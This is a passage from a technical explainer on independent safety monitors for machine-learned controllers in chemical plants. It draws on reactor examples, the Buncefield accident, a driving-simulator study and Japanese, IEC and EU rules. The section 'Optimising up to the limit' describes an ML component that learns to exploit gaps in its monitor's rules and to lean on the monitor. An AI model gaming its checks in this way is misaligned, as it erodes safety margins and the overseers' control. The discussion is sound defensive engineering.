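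Plants have an advantage because a thermometer measures the important quantity without any machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position, however complicated the software flying it. A plant loses this advantage if its monitor depends on a machine-learned estimate of something no instrument measures, such as the amount of unreacted feed.

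### A shared process model

Suppose the thermometer is accurate but the cooler has fouled as before, with heat removal down to 100. The reactor is at 80 °C with a feed of 6 kg/min. The ML component was trained in a simulator with a clean cooler, and it recommends 8.5 kg/min. The proposal check also assumes a clean cooler, so it accepts the recommendation, and the reactor heats toward 105 °C.

A working state check still fires at 88 °C, about 19 minutes later and an hour before the reactor would reach its interlock temperature. If the thermometer also reads 6 °C low, the state check fires after about 41 minutes, when the true temperature is 94 °C.

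Testing the monitor in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, since the simulated cooler never fouls. Engineers need to regularly compare the simulator's predictions with the real plant and test the monitor with wrong values for quantities such as heat removal.

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) tested what happens when a monitor's model goes out of date. The monitor, or "shield", used a calculated braking distance to keep a learned controller from causing collisions. Collisions occurred when the brakes became weaker or the mass became greater than the values in the shield's model. Correcting those values eliminated the collisions in every configuration tested.

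With the correction, the shield intervened more often where the brakes were weak and gave the controller more freedom where they were stronger than before. Retraining the controller as well improved performance in some configurations and made little difference in others. For the fouled reactor, the equivalent correction is to lower the heat removal in the proposal check to 100, which also lowers the permitted feed.

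### Shared computers, assumptions and passwords

A functional safety manager told Heyn and colleagues that a system combining safety-critical and ordinary software needs protected memory and safe communication, so that one can't interfere with the other. In a plant, this means the ML component must not be able to overwrite the monitor's thresholds or use up its computing time. Another interviewee suggested running the monitor on a separate device, because a car's main computer has little spare capacity. That also makes sense in a plant, where another small computer costs little compared with a shutdown.

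A second computer running the same program doesn't protect against errors in that program. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after two navigation units with identical software both shut down because a number was too large for the program to handle. The backup unit failed moments before the active one.

A shared mistaken assumption can make the monitor and the ML component fail together even if they use separate sensors and computers. Suppose the hazard study for the example reactor covered only high temperatures. The ML component's score then penalises only high temperatures, and the monitor checks only for those. Neither guards against the build-up of unreacted feed during a cold start, although both follow the hazard study correctly. People who did not write the ML component's score may notice such a gap if they derive the monitor's rules, especially if they also look at accidents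 in similar plants.

The benefit of such diversity is hard to measure. *Reasoning about the Reliability*, an analysis of two-channel protection systems, finds ample evidence that differently designed channels improve reliability on average, but very little evidence of how much. Its example is the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, which has software-based primary protection and hard-wired secondary protection. In experiments with an aircraft landing system, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that the gains from different types of monitors nearly added up, which suggests that the monitors mostly caught different errors. Each extra monitor also reduced the system's availability.

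A cyberattack differs from the other shared causes because someone is trying to make both the ML component and the monitor fail. An attacker who can send a false recommendation and raise the monitor's limit has no reason to do only one, so multiplying the probabilities of the two failures is meaningless. Changing the monitor's settings should therefore require different access rights from changing the ML component's, and ideally a physical key. Neither set of access rights should give access to the interlock.

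### Maintenance and the Buncefield fire

On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in southern England and exploded. The accident did not involve machine learning, but the depot relied on a gauge for normal operation and an independent switch to stop the filling if the level rose too high. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the British regulator's account of the causes, explains how both failed.

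The tank had been receiving petrol since 18:50 the previous evening. At 03:05 the gauge stuck while the level kept rising. The tank's three high-level alarms depended on the gauge's reading, so none sounded. The supervisors relied on these alarms to control the filling and did not notice the problem. The independent switch should then have closed the inlet valves and sounded its own alarm, but it did neither. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

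The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the contractor, who never established the cause. Many of these incidents were missing from the fault log, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in the working position. Without the padlock, the lever could drop and disable the switch, so a routine test could leave the switch disabled. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the installers left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

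One contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The gauge was unreliable and the switch was often disabled, so each problem made the depot depend more on the other device. Management never examined the two problems together. An overflow was supposed to require two unlikely failures, but while the switch was disabled, the gauge sticking at the wrong moment was enough to cause one.

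The depot had earlier chances to notice the problem. In 2004 it kept the tank in use for about three months after learning that the previous switch was broken. It then fitted the new model without a formal management-of-change process, which should have included a check on whether the test procedure also had to change. Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm if the level stayed constant while fuel was flowing in. A plant monitor can include a similar check for a temperature that stays constant after a large change in feed.

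After the fire, the investigation board recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling and a common method for assessing the required safety integrity level (SIL), according to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, a report from Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

Trust in either the ML component or its monitor could lead plant staff to neglect the other. They may keep using the recommendations while the monitor is out of service because the recommendations have been good for months, or put off investigating a few bad ones because the monitor seems reliable. A simple safeguard is to stop the ML component automatically whenever its monitor is not working. Different people should maintain the two, and each test of the monitor should end with a check that it is active again.

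### Optimising up to the limit

Even a monitor that shares nothing with the ML component may become less effective because of it. An ML component rewarded for higher output tends to run the plant at the edge of what the monitor permits, which removes the margin that used to absorb errors. If the limit is 88 °C and the thermometer reads 6 °C low, an operator who aims for 80 °C gets 86 °C, which is still within the limit. An ML component that aims for 88 °C gets 94 °C and keeps the reactor there.

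Optimisation can also steer the plant towards conditions where the monitor's rules are wrong. Suppose the monitor uses the earlier rule that allows more feed when there is more cooling, and estimates the heat removal from the coolant flow. The estimate is accurate at normal flows, but at very high flows it gives 160 when the true value is 140. The rule then permits a feed of 10.9 kg/min and predicts 88 °C, but the reactor settles at about 98 °C. Operators would seldom run the plant like this, but an ML component might do so regularly, because this is where the rule allows the most feed. It can learn to do this from the association between high coolant flow and high output, without any information about the monitor's error.

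One defence is to cap the estimated heat removal at the highest value that engineers have confirmed on the real plant. If that value is 130, the rule allows no more than 8.8 kg/min, however high the coolant flow. Engineers should also look at which operating conditions the ML component often recommends, and start by checking the rules for those in which the plant has rarely run.

Training with the monitor switched on can also make the ML component depend on the monitor. Suppose the monitor cuts every recommendation above 8.5 kg/min to 8.5, and the training score depends only on the feed that reaches the simulated reactor. Recommendations of 8.5 and 15 kg/min then get the same score, so training does not favor the safe one. If the ML component learns to recommend 15 and the monitor later fails, the reactor temperature rises toward 140 °C.

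Subtracting points during training for every correction by the monitor would give the ML component an incentive to stay within the limit by itself. The plant should also test the component in a simulator without the monitor. If training leaves out the monitor altogether, though, the component can't learn to avoid triggering it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the main system in a self-driving car must account for the emergency brake's behaviour, even if this means choosing a slightly worse manoeuvre, and that designers should therefore develop the layers together.

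### How retraining changes the errors

Retraining usually aims to remove the ML component's most frequent errors. If these are also the errors that the monitor catches, it will miss a larger share of those that remain. Take the ML component with 90 feed errors and 10 fouling errors in 10,000 recommendations, where the monitor missed 10 of the 100 errors. Suppose retraining reduces the feed errors to 10 but increases the fouling errors to 15. The component now makes only a quarter as many dangerous recommendations, but the monitor misses 12.5 of them instead of 10.

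*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed in a driving simulator that a monitor can fail together with the ML component. A neural network learned to drive a car by reinforcement learning, and the researchers saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. The monitor ran conventional software and had a laser scanner, which the network didn't use. It calculated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead and braked if a crash was imminent.

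Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The team first recorded every drive without the monitor. They then replayed the same drives with the monitor running and let it brake in the last two seconds before each crash. The monitor's coverage was the share of crashes that it prevented. These are the results for the lightest traffic:

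| Version of the network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes prevented | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |

Without the monitor, version 5 crashed 42 per cent less often than version 2. With the monitor, it crashed slightly more often than version 2, because the monitor prevented a smaller share of its crashes. This reversal occurred at all four traffic levels. It was largest with twice as many other vehicles on the road, when version 5 had 26 per cent fewer crashes than version 2 without the monitor but 18 per cent more with it.

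If the monitor's coverage measured on version 2 had been used for version 5, the predicted crash rate would have been 0.107 per km, averaged over the traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39 per cent too low. The monitor's coverage depended on the network it was monitoring, even though the monitor had its own sensor and its own conventional software, as guidance on independence usually recommends.

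The experiment proves that the effect is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. The simulated car was extremely unsafe, and all five versions came from a single course of training. The set-up also prevented the monitor from causing crashes itself, for instance by braking suddenly in front of another car. Adding the monitor made every version safer. A plant monitor usually has minutes to act instead of two seconds, so it may stop a larger share of the errors, whatever their type.

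*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) took a network that steers taxiing aircraft and retrained it on cases where it had failed, which made it safer and improved its performance. But according to the study, retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, a common effect in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. Retraining can therefore bring back errors that engineers thought they had removed.

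*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) adds each state where the monitor detects a violation to the data for retraining the controller. It also retrains the controller's certificate, a learned function that is supposed to show that the controller is safe. Retraining can correct the errors that the monitor catches, but the errors it misses never enter the new data, so they may make up a growing share of those that remain. Terrosi and colleagues raise this possibility as a question for future research. Until someone has tested it, a plant that retrains on its monitor's rejections should add dangerous cases from other sources, such as the hazard study, past accidents and interlock trips.

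### Change control

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the ML component and the monitor together after every change to the ML component. Morikawa and Matsubara also call for revalidating the whole ML system after any retraining, because nobody can trace exactly what the retraining has changed. In an ordinary program, by contrast, a reviewer can see which lines are new and focus the tests on what they affect.

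Reassessing the monitor takes longer as the ML component improves, because dangerous recommendations become rarer. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 dangerous recommendation in 10, it has to catch 29 dangerous recommendations in a row. If 1 recommendation in 100 is dangerous, finding 29 takes about 2,900 recommendations, or ten days of operation. If only 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, it takes about 100 days. Engineers can produce the cases faster in a simulator, but then the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. Reusing dangerous cases from earlier versions isn't enough, because the new version may make different errors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, also stresses evaluating a monitor within the system that it protects.

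This makes frequent retraining a lot of work, and continuous learning during operation even harder to justify. A plant can reduce the work by releasing improvements together, perhaps twice a year. Before a new version takes over, it can run alongside the old one for some weeks without affecting the plant, while engineers compare the two versions' recommendations and the monitor's responses. They should keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse.

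Changes to the plant or the monitor need the same attention. A new type of crude, a replaced heat exchanger or a relocated thermometer can make a process model wrong even if the ML component hasn't changed. Even a small increase in the monitor's limit, from 88 to 90 °C, will lead an ML component that optimises up to the limit to run the reactor 2 °C hotter all day. The Japanese guidelines require change management when introducing an ML component alters equipment, systems or procedures, but leave the method to the plant.

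### Does a monitor only move the safety problem?

Heyn and colleagues interviewed a developer of sensor systems who objected that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor" and thought safety should come from the combination of the two. Relying on the monitor alone can make developers less careful with the ML component, and dangerous recommendations then reach the monitor more often. If 1 recommendation in 10 is dangerous and the monitor misses 1 in 10 of those, 1 in 100 recommendations will be dangerous and get past it.

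The usual argument for moving the problem from the ML component to the monitor is that a short conventional rule is far easier to verify than a trained network. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider systems in which one channel is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that engineers can plausibly claim it has no faults. Engineers could not make that claim for an ML component.

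Terrosi and colleagues accept that a simple monitor is easier to verify but call it illusory to think that this is enough. Verification shows that the monitor follows its rules, but not that the rules cover the dangerous situations that the particular ML component creates. The braking monitor in their experiment prevented only 57 per cent of the crashes, and this could have happened even if it had no programming errors.

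Retraining the ML component can weaken some of the monitor's rules more than others. A rule that looks for typical errors, such as sudden jumps in feed, becomes less useful if the retrained component makes different errors. Retraining can't easily weaken a limit on the reactor's actual temperature, because the limit applies whatever the component recommends. This limit works as long as the thermometer is accurate, the correction is fast enough and the danger raises the temperature. It therefore makes sense to build the monitor around limits of this kind and use the other checks to catch problems earlier.

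Some dangers, such as unreacted feed in a cold vessel, don't show up in the temperature until late. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three layers that nuclear plants use for such cases: a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the running plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system on which the safety case ultimately rests. The monitor in a chemical plant resembles the limitation system. It can reduce how often the interlock has to act, but the interlock must still work when both the ML component and the monitor have failed, so it shouldn't share sensors or software with either.

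## How far does a monitor lower the safety demands on the ML component?

A monitor may also reduce the work that plant owners have to do on the ML component itself, which would save money because collecting data and testing for safety-critical use are expensive. Safety credit is the part of a required risk reduction that engineers may attribute to a given protection. Published proposals for how much credit a monitor should get range from one small step to the whole requirement.

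### The Japanese procedure

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes uses four AI safety levels (AISL 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1). AISL 1 corresponds to SIL 1. The three lower levels subdivide functions with no SIL, which functional safety treats as one category. Conventional software in that category needs only ordinary quality control, but machine learning has no established equivalent, so the council wanted finer levels. An AISL determines how thoroughly developers must collect data, train and test, and is not a failure probability.

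The rules below come from the second edition of the guidelines, which Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (消防庁) announced on 30 March 2021. The council intended to update parts of the guidelines as international discussion of functional safety progressed, but there appears to be no later edition.

The first step in the procedure is to decide whether the plant needs a new SIL assessment, the study that sets a SIL for each safety function. It normally does if the functional safety standards apply to the equipment, as they would to a heat-releasing reactor with an interlock. A plant doesn't need a new assessment if it has already confirmed its safety by an established method such as HAZOP, for example because the ML-based system neither starts a dangerous scenario nor helps one to spread. Nor does it need one if independent safety systems of proven reliability keep the equipment safe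 even when the ML component is wrong.

If a plant needs no new assessment, its AISL comes from a table. The rows list the harm a misjudgement could cause, and the columns list the three degrees of human involvement.

| Possible harm | Output takes effect directly | Person confirms the output | Output is supplementary information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury or many serious injuries; direct damage of ¥100 million or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
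| Serious or minor injury; direct damage of ¥10 million or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches; direct damage below ¥10 million | SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| As above, but people can easily avoid the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury; insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst kind of harm determines the table row. Any injury that needs medical attention belongs in the second row or higher, even if nobody misses a day's work, so few accidents at a hot reactor would fit the third row. "SIL assessment" in the table means that the council thinks the demand may be too high for current machine learning and that the simple method is unsuitable. The plant must then carry out the assessment or change the design, for instance by giving people a larger role.

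The table leaves out how often the ML component misjudges. To keep the method simple, the council assumed that misjudgements are always likely, so a component that errs once in ten years gets the same level as one that errs every day.

If an independent safety system of confirmed reliability limits the harm, the plant may choose a lower row. An interlock that rules out both injury and direct damage reduces the level for those harms to 0. A monitor, by contrast, doesn't change the row but lowers the resulting level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1.

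The council allows this reduction only if the monitor corrects dangerous outputs as well as detecting them, was designed on the basis of a SIL assessment, and runs at all times. A software monitor must also be independent of the ML component in the way the previous section described. So a plant that has avoided a SIL assessment for the whole system still needs one for the monitor if it wants the lower level. When the monitor is out of service, the lower level is no longer justified, which is another reason to stop the ML component automatically.

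It is less clear whether a monitor can lower AISL 0.1 to 0. The written procedure seems to allow it, but the council's table marks only the 0.2 entries for reduction, so a cautious plant would stay at 0.1.

### When the plant needs a SIL assessment

In the assessment, engineers work out how much risk reduction the plant needs, divide it among the protections, and see what is left for the ML component. The remainder determines the AISL:

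- **SIL 2 or higher:** The council prohibits this. The plant must change the design and start the procedure again.
- **SIL 1:** The component needs AISL 1.
- **No SIL:** The plant uses the level in the table. If the table shows "SIL assessment", the level is 0.2.

The council based the ban on the high risk to safety and on the state of international discussion in March 2021. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, IEC 61508 also doesn't recommend AI for correcting faults, because such a system can reconfigure itself while running. They also think the functional safety standards don't allow designers to build in an explicit probability of failing to meet a safety requirement. This is a basic difficulty for machine learning, which can give a wrong answer even when its developers have made no mistake.

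AISL 1 doesn't make the component a SIL 1 device, since that would require conformity with IEC 61508. The council suggests using the SIL 1 range, between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100, as a reference for setting a target. It expects developers to adjust the target after trials.

Suppose the ML component in the example reactor sets the feed directly and would drive the reactor to 100 °C once a year if nothing stopped it. The owner wants an unprotected overheating no more than once in 1,000 years, which requires a reduction by a factor of 1,000. The interlock fails on one demand in 50, so it provides a factor of 50, and a further factor of 20 is missing.

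If the ML component had to provide that factor itself, by making dangerous errors 20 times rarer, the reduction required of it would be in the SIL 1 range and it would need AISL 1. If the factor comes instead from a monitor that fails on at most 1 in 20 dangerous recommendations, the component doesn't have to reduce the risk any further. Its result is then "no SIL", which means AISL 0.2 because the table shows "SIL assessment" for direct control.

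If the target were once in 10,000 years, the missing factor would be 200, which is in the SIL 2 range. Under the ban, the owner could not then rely on the ML component to provide that factor, however well the component performs in tests. The owner could build the monitor to SIL 2 or combine a SIL 1 monitor with another independent protection, such as a relief device large enough for this case.

### Classifying the reactor

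If a misjudgement in the example reactor could at worst cause a serious injury, the result depends mainly on what happens to the recommended feed.

| Use of the recommendation | Without a monitor | With a monitor that meets the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Supplementary advice to the operator | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| Operator confirms it before it takes effect | SIL assessment | SIL assessment, which can include the monitor |
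| Takes effect directly | SIL assessment | SIL assessment, which can include the monitor |

The first row assumes that one of the exceptions applies, so the plant can use the simple table. The council excludes the one-step reduction for the other two rows, but a monitor can still be useful there. In the worked case on optimising operation, the council assumes a reliable monitor and an independent shutdown system, concludes that the ML component needs no SIL, and arrives at an AISL between 0 and 0.2. It warns that other plants must make their own assessment.

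If the monitor already helped the reactor reach "no SIL" under direct control, the level stays at 0.2, because using the same monitor to lower it to 0.1 would count the monitor twice.

The difference between the rows gives owners a reason to describe a system as advisory, but the description has to match what operators do. If they accept all 288 recommendations a day without looking at other information, the ML component is in practice controlling the feed. The council also advises owners who plan to automate later to consider first how the level would rise. For this reactor, moving from advice to direct control would require a SIL assessment, even if the ML software stayed the same.

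### What a lower level saves

The AISL leads to one of three levels of requirements for developing the ML component. AISL 0.1 leads to Level 1, AISL 0.2 to Level 2 and AISL 1 to Level 3. AISL 0 adds no special requirements, although ordinary quality control still applies. These are some of the differences:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Record the main causes of declining quality | Analyse the risks to the whole system systematically | Also study past investigations and use methods such as fault trees |
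| Choice of cases | Cover the main risk factors and serious combinations | Cover pairs of values for the most important factors | Set the coverage by engineering analysis, with triples where the risk justifies them |
| Data | Avoid bias when choosing samples | Estimate how often each case occurs and check the data against that | Also measure how well the data cover each case |
| Response to similar inputs | Use standard methods against overfitting | Test with slightly altered data | Guarantee stability formally |
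| Supporting software | Choose reliable software and record why | Test it, and use SIL 1 quality if possible | Check that it has at least SIL 1 quality |

Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 can multiply the work. Suppose the reactor's developers identify six important factors, such as coolant temperature, fouling and feed composition, and divide each into low, medium and high. That gives 18 single values but 135 pairs of values. Covering all triples would mean 540 combinations. One test can cover many combinations at once, but some, such as a badly fouled cooler with warm coolant, may be missing from the plant's records. Developers would need a simulator for those and would have to show that it is valid.

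The requirements for similar inputs become harder to meet because testing is no longer enough. At Level 2, developers could add a small random error to every thermometer reading and see whether the recommended feed jumps. At Level 3, they would have to prove that no error within a certain range can make the feed jump. The council described methods for such proofs as a subject of recent research that might help developers in future.

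A monitor that lowers the reactor's AISL from 0.2 to 0.1 may save much less work than it seems to, because the guidelines also grade performance, meaning how well the component improves production or efficiency. The performance grades are AIPL 0, 1 and 2. AIPL 2 leads to the same Level 2 as AISL 0.2, and the stricter of the two grades applies. In a practical example from the oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks, the component had to keep production and energy efficiency above a certain level, and it received AIPL 2. In a case like that, lowering the AISL leaves nearly all the requirements at Level 2. The main exception is how evenly the data represent different situations, for which safety and performance have separate requirements.

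The council makes a concession for optimising operation that may help developers more than a one-step reduction. Developers don't have to keep dangerous outputs as close to zero as possible if the ML component has no safety function and the monitor and the operator prevent dangerous parameters from taking effect. This is risky where the monitor misses some dangerous outputs, because the number the component produces then still affects how often the reactor overheats. A plant that uses this concession should set its own upper limit on dangerous recommendations.

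Reaching a level also doesn't prove that a component makes few errors. Developers may satisfy a requirement by meeting it or by explaining why it doesn't apply, so two components with AISL 0.2 can have very different error rates. The council therefore also asks for sufficient testing, with numerical targets that the plant owner and the developer agree on.

### One step, full transfer or shared responsibility?

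Morikawa and Matsubara, whose proposals mainly concern self-driving cars, let a monitor lower the demands on the ML component much further. They treat the component as not safety-related if the monitor is sufficiently independent and engineers have removed the causes of common and cascading failures. The component then needs only ordinary quality management, but the monitor takes over the whole SIL that the component would have had. If protection against overheating requires SIL 2, for example, engineers must develop the monitor to SIL 2.

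Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) agree in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that the safety requirements can move to a simpler monitor, but only if the monitor can detect every way the complex component can fail and intervene. Otherwise, the component keeps some of the requirements.

Skoglund and colleagues studied an AI component that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging, which can overheat the battery and, in extreme cases, start a thermal runaway. A monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block an estimate before this happens. The researchers went through the usual faults of a sensor and assigned the measures against each to the monitor or to the AI component. The component still had to handle several faults, including values that stick within the normal range, constant offsets and oscillations. They paid particular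 attention to faults that make the estimate too low, because they associated these with the worst hazard, gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment.

A weak and a strong monitor for the example reactor show how far these views differ. The weak monitor is a fixed cap of 8.5 kg/min. It runs on its own computer and has flawless logic, but it doesn't react to a fouled cooler. The strong monitor has its own thermometer, a proposal check, a state check, and a fallback controller that can cut the feed in time.

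| View | Weak monitor | Strong monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Liaison Council's one-step rule | Advisory use: AISL falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | The same |
| Morikawa and Matsubara | ML component counts as not safety-related if the cap is independent | ML component counts as not safety-related |
| Skoglund and colleagues | ML component stays responsible for the fouled cooler | Monitor carries the whole requirement for overheating |

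The one-step rule gives both monitors the same credit if engineers designed both from a SIL assessment. That is too much credit for the cap and too little for the strong monitor. The excess credit for the cap does limited harm, because the rule applies only where the possible injury is slight or a person makes the decision. The rule is also easy to apply, and an owner can't use it to justify skipping all the work on the ML component.

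The cap satisfies Morikawa and Matsubara's conditions, which concern independence. But with heat removal down to 100, it would still let the ML component heat the reactor to 105 °C. An analysis of shared failures wouldn't reveal this, because nothing in the monitor would have failed. Morikawa and Matsubara could object that a monitor built to the original SIL has to meet the original safety requirement, which the cap doesn't. That is a fair reading of their proposal, but the conditions they set out don't include this requirement.

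In the approach of Skoglund and colleagues, an engineer lists the ways the ML component can cause harm and checks which of them the monitor can stop. Here the monitor can stop a jump in feed, but not a feed rate that is too high for a fouled cooler. The ML component would therefore have to recommend less feed whenever the cooler is fouled. Developers would find it hard to prove that it always will, so adding a state check is the better solution.

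The weak point of this method is that the list of failures may be incomplete. The engineer may overlook a failure, and retraining may introduce a new one. A limit on the measured temperature covers unlisted causes of overheating, but the engineer cannot credit the monitor with protection against unreacted feed in a cold vessel unless it checks for that separately.

Even full responsibility on the monitor's side doesn't make the ML component's error rate irrelevant. Take the earlier assumption of one dangerous recommendation a year and an interlock that fails on one demand in 50. The reactor then overheats without protection as follows:

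| Dangerous recommendations | Weak monitor, misses 1 in 2 | Strong monitor, misses 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | Once in 100 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 10 a year | Once in 10 years | Once in 500 years |

With the strong monitor, the owner's target of once in 1,000 years allows up to five dangerous recommendations a year. If an update raised the number to ten, the plant would miss its target even though the monitor worked as well as before. It is therefore too simple to label the ML component "not safety-related". The owner can relax the demands on it considerably, but has to keep counting its dangerous recommendations.

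Morikawa and Matsubara also consider replacing the monitor with three or more ML components that differ in design, inputs or training data. They think a simultaneous error by all of them might count under the standards as unlikely enough to need no further measures. But they concede that each component may still have to meet the original safety level. The Liaison Council's position on redundant models rules out this approach for Japanese plants that follow the guidelines.

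### How IEC 61511 counts the monitor

The council itself points out that a plant can follow the Japanese guidelines without conforming to IEC 61511. A plant that applies the standard must also account for the monitor in its calculation of protection layers. IEC 61511 has no special rule for monitors of ML components, but its general rules on control systems limit how much credit the plant can take for the monitor.

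Under the first limit, engineers may not assume that the control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they have developed it to the standard. If the ML component sends its values directly to the control system, it makes sense to apply the same limit to both together. An owner then couldn't claim that the component makes a dangerous error only once in 100 years, even after excellent test results.

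The second limit is that each protection inside the ordinary control system may count for a risk reduction of no more than a factor of 10. If the control system itself caused the problem, only one such protection may count, and it must be separate enough from the cause. If the cause lies elsewhere, two may count.

In the example, a monitor in the ordinary control system would therefore provide a factor of 10 at most. Multiplied by the interlock's factor of 50, that makes 500, so an overheating would occur once in 500 years instead of the required once in 1,000 years. If the control system also generates the operator's alarm at 90 °C, the owner can't count the alarm to close the gap, because the ML component's error started in the control system. The owner would have to build the monitor as a separate safety function with SIL 1 or improve another layer.

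A high SIL can't make up for gaps in the monitor's rule. Suppose the fixed cap works 99 times out of 100, but half of the dangerous recommendations involve a fouled cooler, which the cap's rule doesn't cover. The cap then stops 49.5 per cent of the dangerous recommendations, a risk reduction factor of about 2. Adding a state check can raise that factor much more than improving the hardware, which could stop at most 50 per cent.

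Engineers also have to count each protection only once. If the monitor orders its corrections through the same feed valve that the interlock closes, a stuck valve disables both, and multiplying 20 by 50 overstates the protection. A separate shut-off valve for the interlock avoids this.

### International guidance on AI and functional safety

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it sets no binding requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. A plant monitor belongs to the last group. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards didn't cover AI at the time, and some explicitly prohibited it.

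The report classifies AI by two questions: how far the existing standards can cover the technology, and what influence the AI has on safety. The second gives the usage levels:

- **Level A:** the AI is part of the running safety system. Level A1 allows it to make automatic decisions in the safety function, and A2 doesn't, as with a diagnostic aid.
- **Level B:** engineers use the AI only to develop the safety system, again with or without automatic decisions.
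- **Level C:** the AI isn't part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly.
- **Level D:** the AI has no effect on the safety function, because the design separates the two and controls the AI's behaviour sufficiently.

The feed recommender in the example would probably be at level C. It performs no safety function, but each bad recommendation can place a demand on the interlock. A strong, independent monitor would support level D instead. The fixed cap gives little support for level D, since the component could still overheat the fouled reactor. Much as in the analysis by Skoglund and colleagues, the credit for a monitor therefore depends on which bad recommendations can still pass it.

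ISO/IEC describes two architectures that correspond to the monitors in earlier sections. In one, a mechanism detects a problem and switches to something else, as the Simplex architecture does. In the other, a supervision function constrains the system's behaviour to safe limits, as clipping does. A plant monitor can combine them by clipping small excesses and switching to the fallback controller for larger ones.

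The report also raises the concern that a model that keeps learning in operation moves away from the behaviour engineers tested, which undermines the evidence for its safety and any safety credit based on that evidence.

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn this kind of guidance into requirements. They plan three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples, which were still drafts in 2025. Until the specification is published, a plant can use TR 5469 to organise its arguments, but the SIL for the monitor has to come from IEC 61508 or IEC 61511.

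### Legal duties in Japan and the European Union

The Japanese guidelines don't replace any legal duty, but they play a part in one area of law, statutory inspections under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act. In 2020 the government revised a notification under the Act to make clear that plants can use AI in these inspections. According to the council, the notification requires plants to take safety into account by consulting material such as the guidelines. The notification covers inspections, so it doesn't make a monitor compulsory for a system that recommends feed rates.

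The European Union's AI Act (2024) sorts systems into legal categories instead of safety levels. "High-risk" systems face its strictest duties, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An ML component in a plant can count as high-risk in two ways.

One basis for classing ML software as high-risk is a list of uses. The list includes safety components in managing and operating the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production or refining as such. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a gas supplier and outside the list at a chemical plant.

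The other way an AI system can be high-risk is as a safety component of a product that needs an independent assessment under certain EU product laws, such as those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. This matters most to manufacturers who sell equipment with AI built in. An owner who adds a recommendation system to an existing reactor would have to check whether the system counts as part of such a product.

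The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A monitor may affect whether an ML component counts as a safety component. The Act's original definition covers parts that perform a safety function and parts whose failure endangers people or property. A feed recommender performs no safety function, but without protection its failure could injure someone. An owner with a strong monitor and an independent interlock can argue that a failure of the recommender alone no longer creates that danger. The Act has no equivalent of the one-step reduction, so the owner would have to base this argument on the plant's own hazard study.

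The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023) applies to machinery such as compressors and pumps from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning, have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour and ensure a safety function. It is open to interpretation whether a network that stops learning after installation counts as self-evolving. A rule-based monitor clearly doesn't, so a manufacturer can avoid this category by leaving the safety function to such a monitor.

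The regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems with some autonomy not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that it be possible to correct the machine at all times. If an ML component sets a compressor's speed, a conventional monitor that enforces the permitted speeds and the distance from surge would be a natural way to meet both requirements.

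## What monitoring do plants that run on ML recommendations use?

Plant owners have published far more about what their ML components achieve than about the checks on them. They do report whether a component moves valves itself or advises an operator, and usually which protections they rely on. The best-documented plant, a butadiene unit in Yokkaichi, Japan, relies on its existing interlocks and on operators who can switch the AI off.

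### The Japanese examples of March 2021

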